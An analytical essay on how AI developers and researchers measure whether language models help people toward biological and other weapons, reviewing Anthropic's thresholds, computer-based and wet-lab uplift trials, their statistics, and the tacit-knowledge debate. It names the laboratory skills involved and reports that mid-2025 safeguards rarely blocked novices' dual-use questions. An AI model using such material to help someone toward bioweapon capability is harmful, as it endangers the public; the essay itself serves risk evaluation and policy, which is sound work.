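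Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to biological threats with pandemic potential, because a single success could be catastrophic and AI might help attackers overcome gaps in knowledge and skill. Anthropic considers chemical weapons less likely to cause harm on that scale, because an attacker would probably have to combine many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to intervene.

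That argument is reasonable for the largest disasters but weaker for smaller ones. Aum Shinrikyo's deadly attacks, for instance, were chemical. A government worried about attacks on that scale would have good reason to want chemical tests too.

Biology is probably also easier to study in public. Researchers can observe many of the same skills with a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, and independent organisations such as SecureBio have built tests that several developers share. Each developer can easily use them to compare a new model with older ones, which encourages further biological testing.

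### Why Anthropic's thresholds name only two kinds

In May 2025, Anthropic had capability thresholds for all four kinds of weapon. By the February 2026 Risk Report, which follows the third version of its policy, only those for chemical and biological weapons remained. In its update notes, the company calls that version a "comprehensive rewrite" but doesn't mention the narrower scope.

The Risk Report's criteria for choosing threats suggest why it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high damage with high likelihood, give AI a clear role beyond what other technology already makes possible, and are consistent with history. Nuclear weapons easily meet the standard for damage, but if material is the main obstacle, AI's role is harder to see. Radiological weapons would probably not do enough damage. This explanation is inferred from the criteria,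 which don't fully explain why chemical weapons stayed, given what Anthropic says about their scale.

Anthropic's usage policy still prohibits radiological and nuclear misuse. But the advance commitment is gone, so no level of nuclear ability in a future model would cross one of the company's thresholds, whatever the NNSA's testers found.

### Why biological results can't stand in for the others

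A trial in which novices fail at biological work may show that they lacked laboratory skill, but it can't show that controls on precursors would stop a chemical attacker or that a hospital has locked up its radioactive sources. Nor can nuclear risk be inferred from an alarming biological result, because a model could make people much better at laboratory work without bringing them any closer to fissile material.

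A high score in one field doesn't imply a high score in another. Models learn biology from a large open literature, but much of the engineering of nuclear weapons has never been public. A model that outscores virologists might therefore know little about nuclear weapons engineering beyond what is in textbooks.

Verdicts on "chemical and biological" weapons need particular care because they may rest on biological evidence alone. Every test in the Risk Report's table of Claude's chemical and biological capabilities is biological. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, says the newest automated test for CB-2 that it knows of involves designing RNA sequences, which is also biology. On this evidence, it is sensible to treat a model as dangerous in both fields as a precaution, but not to clear it in both, because a model that is weak at biology could still be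 useful to a chemist.

Tests of safeguards have the same gap. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a general way past its classifiers, but the eight questions they must get Claude to answer are all about biology. It has also tested whether its models can help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no similar test for the controls on chemical precursors, radioactive sources or fissile material, although they are among the main obstacles to an attacker.

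## Trials in which people plan and solve problems on a computer

Nearly all published trials with people concern biology, and the simplest kind takes place at a computer. One group has a model and the other has only the internet, and both write a plan or answer difficult laboratory questions. Experts mark the plans against a rubric, which lists what a good plan must contain, or the researchers check the answers against a key. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and the groups are large enough, a difference in average scores probably comes from the model.

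These trials supply the baseline that the MIT classroom exercise and the New York Times transcripts lacked. They also include the user, unlike tests of the model alone. Someone who questions a model for hours may get more from it than a tester who asks once, while someone who asks the wrong question or distrusts a correct answer will get less.

Trials with people can also distinguish between models that all score close to perfectly on multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models are reaching such scores on most public tests of biological risk.

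But trials are slow and expensive, so developers don't run them for every model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that when the company updated Claude Opus 4 a month later, it ran only automated tests because it judged the new version too similar to the old one to need a full assessment. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it might omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

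### Two early trials that found no clear effect

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published the early trials that sceptics cited that year. RAND had twelve teams of three role-play attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Experts scored the plans for feasibility and found no statistically significant difference between the teams with a chatbot and those without.

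OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

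These results are weak evidence that the models gave no help, because both trials were so small that they could reliably detect only a large effect. With 25 biologists in each group, OpenAI had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary.) RAND compared a group of four teams with a group of eight, so the difference had to be nearly two standard deviations for RAND to have the same chance of detecting it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called OpenAI's results "deeply worrisome" at the time.

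The models were also much weaker than today's. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2023 experiment that found no significant effect on attack plans, and argues that Anthropic's later results with a similar design update that finding.

### Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial

Anthropic reported those results with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside companies, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

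| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

In an earlier round, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The Sonnet 4 figure may be too low because the group used an early version that was probably less capable than the finished model.

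Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the company considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

That caution was reasonable because the groups were small. If the ±13% is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so the true value could easily have been above 2.8.

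The upper threshold was less sensible, because no model could have reached it. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative test for significant additional risk was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, that was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore have put Opus 4 in the acceptable or uncertain range, but not in the dangerous one.

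All the participants' plans also had critical failures, although the plans of those with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer. A plan could earn most of the points on the rubric and still not work.

### Later trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's later trials used a different task and different people. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic no longer listed the acquisition-planning trial among its tests. It instead reported a trial in which experts with doctorate-level training had to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Deloitte's rubric had 18 critical points, and failing any one of them would probably make the protocol useless. Anthropic ran a similar trial in April 2026 with biologists who had no background in biological weapons or defence.

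| Model | Average score | Ratio to its own internet-only group | Critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Not stated | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | Not stated | 4.3 |

The ratio rose only slightly from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, although the score rose a lot. People in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and the extra time also helped the internet-only group. Dividing each score by its ratio gives internet-only scores of about 27% in the earlier trial and 34% in the later one. If Anthropic had compared the Opus 4.5 users with the earlier internet-only group, the ratio would have been about 2.4, but part of that would have come from the extra days.

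The ten people who used Opus 4.6 made more critical failures on average than those who used Opus 4.5, an older model. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, although both groups could spend only 16 hours on the task. These trials are noisy, and the difference may be chance.

Mythos Preview did best. According to Anthropic, the 12 people who used it wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. None of the protocols was complete, and all but two had at least four critical failures. Anthropic also had the model attempt the task alone five times, averaging 4.0 failures per attempt. A summary of the system card, *Section 2*, gives average scores of 27% for the internet-only group and 68% for the model working alone.

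Anthropic made its threshold for a notable result much stricter between the two trials. In November 2025, it said that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. It called these thresholds highly conservative and warned that it might change them. In April 2026, it required fewer than 1.8 failures. Mythos Preview would have met the old threshold for failures but missed the new one by a wide margin.

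The stricter threshold is easier to defend on its merits, although the timing of the change invites suspicion. If a protocol had the same independent chance of failing at each of the 18 points, about 0.6% of protocols would have no failures when the average was 4.5 (0.75¹⁸), compared with about 15% when the average was 1.8 (0.9¹⁸). The old threshold could therefore have signalled danger when almost nobody was producing a usable protocol.

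Anthropic also asked ten biologists with doctorates to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. External experts judged that no plan had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The exercise compared Mythos Preview with earlier models, so it couldn't measure how much the model helped beyond what people could do with the internet alone.

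A tabletop exercise in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared specialists in plant disease with general microbiologists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists and three had generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this because every team used it.

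### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

The largest of the recent trials did not include weapons planning. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers.

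Six of the eight sets of tasks consisted of written questions, including LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The other two involved coding and work in several steps. Participants had an hour and a half for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every 30 minutes they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

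People in the internet-only condition had to avoid AI-written search summaries. The others could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the trial doesn't show what current models would add.

Averaged over all the tasks and adjusted for variability, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as "4.16× more accurate", which overstates the change because 4.16 is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or 18% accuracy. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points.

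Starting from 5%, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

The table gives the results for individual sets.

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | Experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | Experts 31.0%; average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower than with models | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%; best model alone 49.2% |
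| LAB-Bench | Lower than with models | 42.2% | Best model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | Lower than with models | 27.8% | Best model alone 21.1% |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | Both groups scored zero on another of the three |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Difference not statistically significant |

The all-or-nothing marking of the Virology Capabilities Test exaggerates gaps between people, as it does between models. If each question had six independent statements, as in the earlier example, the internet-only group would have judged about 61% of statements correctly and the group with models about 81%, a much smaller gap than the fivefold difference in their scores. People with models also did better when the researchers used a measure that gives partial credit.

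Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore an expert with less time and no model on a written test. It doesn't show how an expert with a model would have done.

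### The exception in long-form virology

Models gave participants no measurable advantage on long-form virology, the 13-hour task. Of the tasks tested, it most resembled planning an experiment, because participants had to complete six connected parts in order.

The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. Nobody had to search for the right source, so the task was to understand it. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding and choosing information. That would count against the argument that a model adds nothing by repeating public facts, because the paper was public and people might still have needed help to find it.

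The result is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. The researchers planned for only 15 participants on this task, so they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. They also left a required section out of the instructions by mistake and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the final part. The group with models did better on one part of the task and worse on three others.

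### Models that did better than their users

On most sets that allowed a comparison, the best model working alone beat the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, it scored nearly twice as high as they did. Novices must often have rejected or changed correct answers, or prompted the models in ways that produced worse ones.

One possible cause is that participants checked the models' answers. The published percentages suggest that 83% of participants with models tried to verify those answers, and that about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which is consistent with copying being a good strategy on a test where the model is better than the user.

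It may be a poor strategy in a real project, because one wrong step copied into a long procedure can ruin everything after it, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses only one mark. Participants were also bad at judging when they were right. Among those who said they were 100% confident, people with models got about 45% correct and people without them got about 35%.

Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception, with novices scoring higher than any model alone. But some participants had found its questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early. The trial also used only 18 questions from the exam, with one participant assigned to each.

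Because of the gap between what a model can do and what users get from it, these trials could underestimate what a more practised user would achieve, and a test of the model alone can overestimate what a beginner would achieve with it. Developers need both results, and the difference between them will probably change as people learn to use models better.

### Did the safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting relevant information despite safeguards. This is the share of participants whose written replies after each task showed no sign of difficulty in getting past a refusal, as judged by language models. Participants don't seem to have been asked about this difficulty directly, because the questions covered where the models had been helpful or frustrating and didn't mention safeguards.

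Someone would count as having had no difficulty if they met a refusal and didn't mention it, or if their questions never triggered a safeguard, which could easily happen on tests of ordinary laboratory knowledge. The marking also may not have been very reliable, since 22% of records from the internet-only condition were marked as mentioning a model refusing, even though nobody in that condition was allowed to use a model.

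The percentages published for people with models don't quite fit the description of the sample. They all fit a total of 77 records, 69 of which showed no difficulty, but they can't all be correct for any total up to 57. Some participants may therefore have been counted more than once.

The finding still suggests that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely stopped novices from working on dual-use biology questions. It doesn't show that nine in ten people could get help with a weapon, and it provides little evidence about the stricter classifiers developers have added since.

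### What small samples and knowing participants do to the results

The total of 57 participants is a misleading guide to the evidence behind each result. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, and the other 47 mostly did one coding task each. Judging by the planned numbers of tasks, the ten made about 390 of roughly 450 attempts. They alternated between working with and without models, which is a good way to cancel out differences in ability, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted for variability. But hundreds of answers from ten people can't show how much the results would have differed with another ten. Several participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which could have made them better users than most novices.

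Participants in all these trials knew whether they had a model, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those without a model may have expected to fail and given up sooner. Scale AI and SecureBio paid participants by the hour, with no reward for a good score. That reduced the temptation to cheat with a private chatbot, but gave participants less reason to persist than a committed attacker would have.

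Blinding the graders is easier, and it matters more for plans than for answers that can be checked against a key. In its account of the acquisition trial, Anthropic doesn't say whether Deloitte knew which group had written each plan. Removing the labels might not have been enough, because Zhang and colleagues found that people with models wrote longer responses with more step-by-step lists. A grader might recognise that style, or reward a plan for looking thorough.

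### Whether a better score predicts success

People may be unable to carry out a plan that scores well. Anthropic acknowledges that writing a protocol "may correlate poorly to real-world execution", and says that a large gap would remain even after a perfect score in its later trial. Acquisition plans are even further from a finished weapon. None of these trials tested whether participants with better plans did better work in a laboratory.

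Test questions have another weakness as predictors. Each one is presented separately, is already clearly stated, and has a known answer. A person with a real project has to notice a problem and describe it before a model can help. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this weakness by including longer tasks, but most of the 450 attempts were on separate questions.

The trials may exaggerate the danger, but a ratio of scores can also understate it. A score of 63% on a rubric doesn't mean a 63% chance of having a workable plan. In the acquisition trial, every plan had a critical failure, both with and without Claude, so the ratio of 2.53 is almost no guide to how much Claude raised the chance of producing a workable plan.

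In the protocol trial, people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures out of 18, and people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, about a third fewer. If failures were independent and equally likely at every point, the chance of a protocol with no critical failures would have risen about 27-fold, from about 0.03% to 0.7%. Both chances are tiny, and the failures are surely not fully independent. Still, a modest improvement in the average score could accompany a large proportional rise in the chance of a plan that works, and a group of 12 people would be far too small to reveal that rise.

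## Laboratory trials and the dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers have to test people in a laboratory to learn whether they can do the work and not only describe it. These experiments are called wet-lab trials because participants handle real samples. The main reason to expect models to help less in these trials than on written tasks is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing.

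### The Active Site trial

The largest wet-lab trial so far took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Google also used this trial in its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from "Panoplia Laboratories", which is Active Site's former name, according to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026). Google therefore relied on the trial about three months before outsiders could read it.

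The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject and about a third studied another science, engineering or mathematics, so their backgrounds were closer to Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" than to those of the general public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use both models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

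Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for achieving it. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The other two were a warm-up task of measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task of measuring RNA.

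The design avoided several weaknesses of earlier studies. The organisers blocked AI-written search summaries for the internet group, along with email and chat, so that participants couldn't ask friends for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, although they may still have refused some requests. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

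That measure was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), and so did five with only the internet (6.6%). The table adds the results for single tasks, as given in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
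| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

### Why so few finishers settle so little

Only nine people finished, which is too few to prove that models gave no uplift. The two groups' rates would have been almost equal if one fewer person in the internet group had finished, and the model group's rate would have been higher if two more of its members had finished.

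Five people in the internet group finished, so the test that Hong and colleagues used would have required 13 finishers in the other group, or 17%, for a significant result. Even if models doubled people's chance of success, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues had not planned for so few successes. Their pilot work suggested that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would finish, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. Biologists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Once the researchers knew the actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

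The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. The forecasters expected a ratio of 2.25 (27% versus 12%), which is within that range.

The forecast does much worse when the effect is measured in percentage points. It implied a gain of 15 points, whereas a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn large numbers of novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether they multiplied a small chance of success. Anyone applying the result to a real attack, where success would presumably be much rarer, has to decide whether the ratio or the percentage-point difference carries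 over.

According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of present risk somewhat. That seems fair, because both groups did worse than expected, which matters for the danger to the public even if the uplift remains uncertain.

### Help that stopped short of success

Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, with success rates of 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025).

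This is suggestive, but less solid than the second P value makes it look. Excluding dropouts weakens the protection of random assignment, because people in different groups may leave for different reasons. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one P value would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

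The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in people's skill and in task difficulty. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. They put the probability that AI models help at all at about 86%.

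The researchers chose this analysis after the trial produced too few successes, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It also covers one task at a time, and the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The models look most helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the other group on all but one, the last step of joining DNA. (Active Site's shorter summary lists 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16.) The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

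The 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage could be counted several times. The researchers had also registered one milestone for each task in advance, and the group with models did slightly worse on the milestone for producing a virus. Still, getting further could matter a great deal to someone with more than eight weeks, because a person who fails near the end has more to learn from than one stuck at the start, and may succeed next time.

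Over the course of the trial, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. That makes sense for tasks such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which are easier to learn from a video than from text. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a picture to ask about what they were seeing.

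The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The virus was also simpler to make than some that cause disease. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and become much better at using models. It is hard to say which differences matter more, so the trial's success rates could be higher or lower than an attacker's chances.

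### Smaller trials, and tasks that are too easy

The Active Site tasks were so hard that few people finished. Earlier trials had the opposite problem.

In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and the rest with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so Claude had almost no room to improve on the internet group's results. Anthropic instead took the results to suggest that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, and it helped to pay for the Active Site trial to investigate further. The 2024 trial was too small, and its procedures too simple, to justify much more than that further research.

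*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure using harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the model about a quarter of the time.

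After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had finished. The number for the others is unclear because the paper describes one more success, which would make two, but gives a total of three. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. While designing the study, they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model largely avoided such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials of this kind will usually be too small for statistical significance and should concentrate on how a model helps or hinders people.

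The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives more positive results. In the institute's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report doesn't give the number of participants or the results of a group without a model, so the finding doesn't measure uplift. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

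In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not significantly predict success at growing cells, but that result was also imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), so the two findings may not conflict.

In the institute's written task, non-experts who used models to write a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute had tested a selection of AI-written procedures in a real laboratory to validate its scoring. Most computer-based trials don't include this kind of check.

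### What SecureBio and RAND found in the transcripts

When novices fail with a model's help, the cause may be their own lack of manual skill or the model's advice. The first reports of the Active Site trial suggested that manual skill was the bigger problem, at least in the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and decide how to join them. This step required only analysis, so a good model should have been able to do it. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56, or about 21%, went on to succeed.

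*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. The researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used. Many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones.

In their last attempt, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of them joined the pieces by an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the earlier count implied.

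The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone. The people who made workable choices may have been more careful or more able, in which case the others would have done worse even with the right pieces. Still, 17 of the 29 failed, so laboratory skill or some other part of the work remained a serious obstacle.

A rough estimate of how much the advice could have mattered assumes that all 60 people who requested materials made workable choices and that 41% of them then succeeded. That would have meant about 25 successes among the 77 people with models, or 32%, compared with the 16% of them who succeeded in the trial and 18% in the internet group. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who chose badly had the same manual skill as those who chose well.

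Other evidence supports the view that the models were partly to blame. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The UK AI Security Institute also found in 2025 that models struggled to complete this kind of design from start to finish, even when they could find the information it required.

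Some of the advice in the trial's DNA task was wrong, and the novices couldn't tell, so "accurate but incomplete" doesn't describe it. Wrong advice is also a less durable protection against misuse than missing skill, because developers are trying to make their models more accurate for every other purpose.

### Would 2026 models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes their study found, and handle poorly written questions much better than mid-2025 models did. The researchers suggest that a future trial could find greater uplift. The improvement on poorly written questions may matter most for novices.

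But even if a newer model gives better answers to questions from an old trial, that can't replace a new trial, because what a person asks next depends on the previous answer. Once the newer model gives different advice, the rest of the old transcript no longer shows what the person would have said. They might have reached the right choice quickly, misunderstood the better advice, or ignored it in favour of a video. The transcript also can't show whether the laboratory work would have gone well.

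Rodriguez and colleagues chose a subtask that was easy to check and that they expected models to be good at. Improvement on it doesn't imply the same improvement in judging a dish of cells from a blurred photograph.

There appears to be no published wet-lab trial in which people used 2026 models. The closest new evidence comes from a test of models without human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from 6 November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. This data includes the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are common in real laboratories, so the tasks are closer to a novice's problems than a quiz based on published figures would be.

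New trials are slow to arrange. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post argues that money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial, since a leading set of biology questions cost even more. The post proposes trials about twice a year, separate from any model's release, to check whether the cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

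That would be enough only if developers could tighten their safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do for open-weight models.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The reanalysis hasn't ended the dispute over tacit knowledge, partly because people use the term for very different things. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article from SecureBio, set out three kinds that earlier researchers had distinguished:

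- **Weak tacit knowledge** is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, or has written somewhere hard to find. A cook may know that one oven runs hot without ever mentioning it in a recipe.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is in the body, like the feel of dough that has had enough kneading. People acquire it mostly by practising.
- **Communal tacit knowledge** belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together. In a restaurant kitchen, no single cook may know everything that makes the service run smoothly.

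A language model should be most useful for weak tacit knowledge, because this can be put into words. The model may have learned an unwritten rule from thousands of scattered remarks, or be able to infer it. It is less help with somatic knowledge, because it can describe a movement but can't practise it for anyone. With communal knowledge, it might replace some of a colleague's advice, provided that its own advice is right.

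The Active Site results fit this division only loosely. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, which is supposed to depend on touch and a practised eye. They didn't help with joining DNA, even though that task began with a problem that could be solved entirely on a screen. The strengths of the models of the time mattered at least as much as the kind of knowledge involved.

### Does inexperience protect against novices?

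In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, made the best-known case that know-how is a strong barrier. She studied government weapons programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, as well as Aum Shinrikyo. Such programmes struggled even with money, trained scientists and written procedures. Experienced teams held much of the know-how, which was hard to transfer elsewhere, and secrecy made this worse by separating people who could have learned from each other.

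The argument seems to apply even more strongly to novices. If state-backed professionals had trouble using one another's written instructions, a beginner alone with a chatbot should have far more. Some scientists still hold this view. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent is "not as simple" as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, likewise describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, and calls the laboratory evidence on uplift mixed.

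Jia and colleagues cite the book as an example of the view they oppose. They argue that treating all laboratory skill as one barrier is misleading, and they use their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long different skills take to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
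| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but they claim that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which are well documented and already common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international bioengineering competition. Many procedures also tolerate a fair amount of error.

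The numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, which hardly anyone denies. They are weaker evidence about people learning alone. Students have teachers and classmates who correct them, and SecureBio's own table shows that even the simplest skills take longer to learn without supervision. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can't easily ask for that kind of help, and neither could Aum Shinrikyo.

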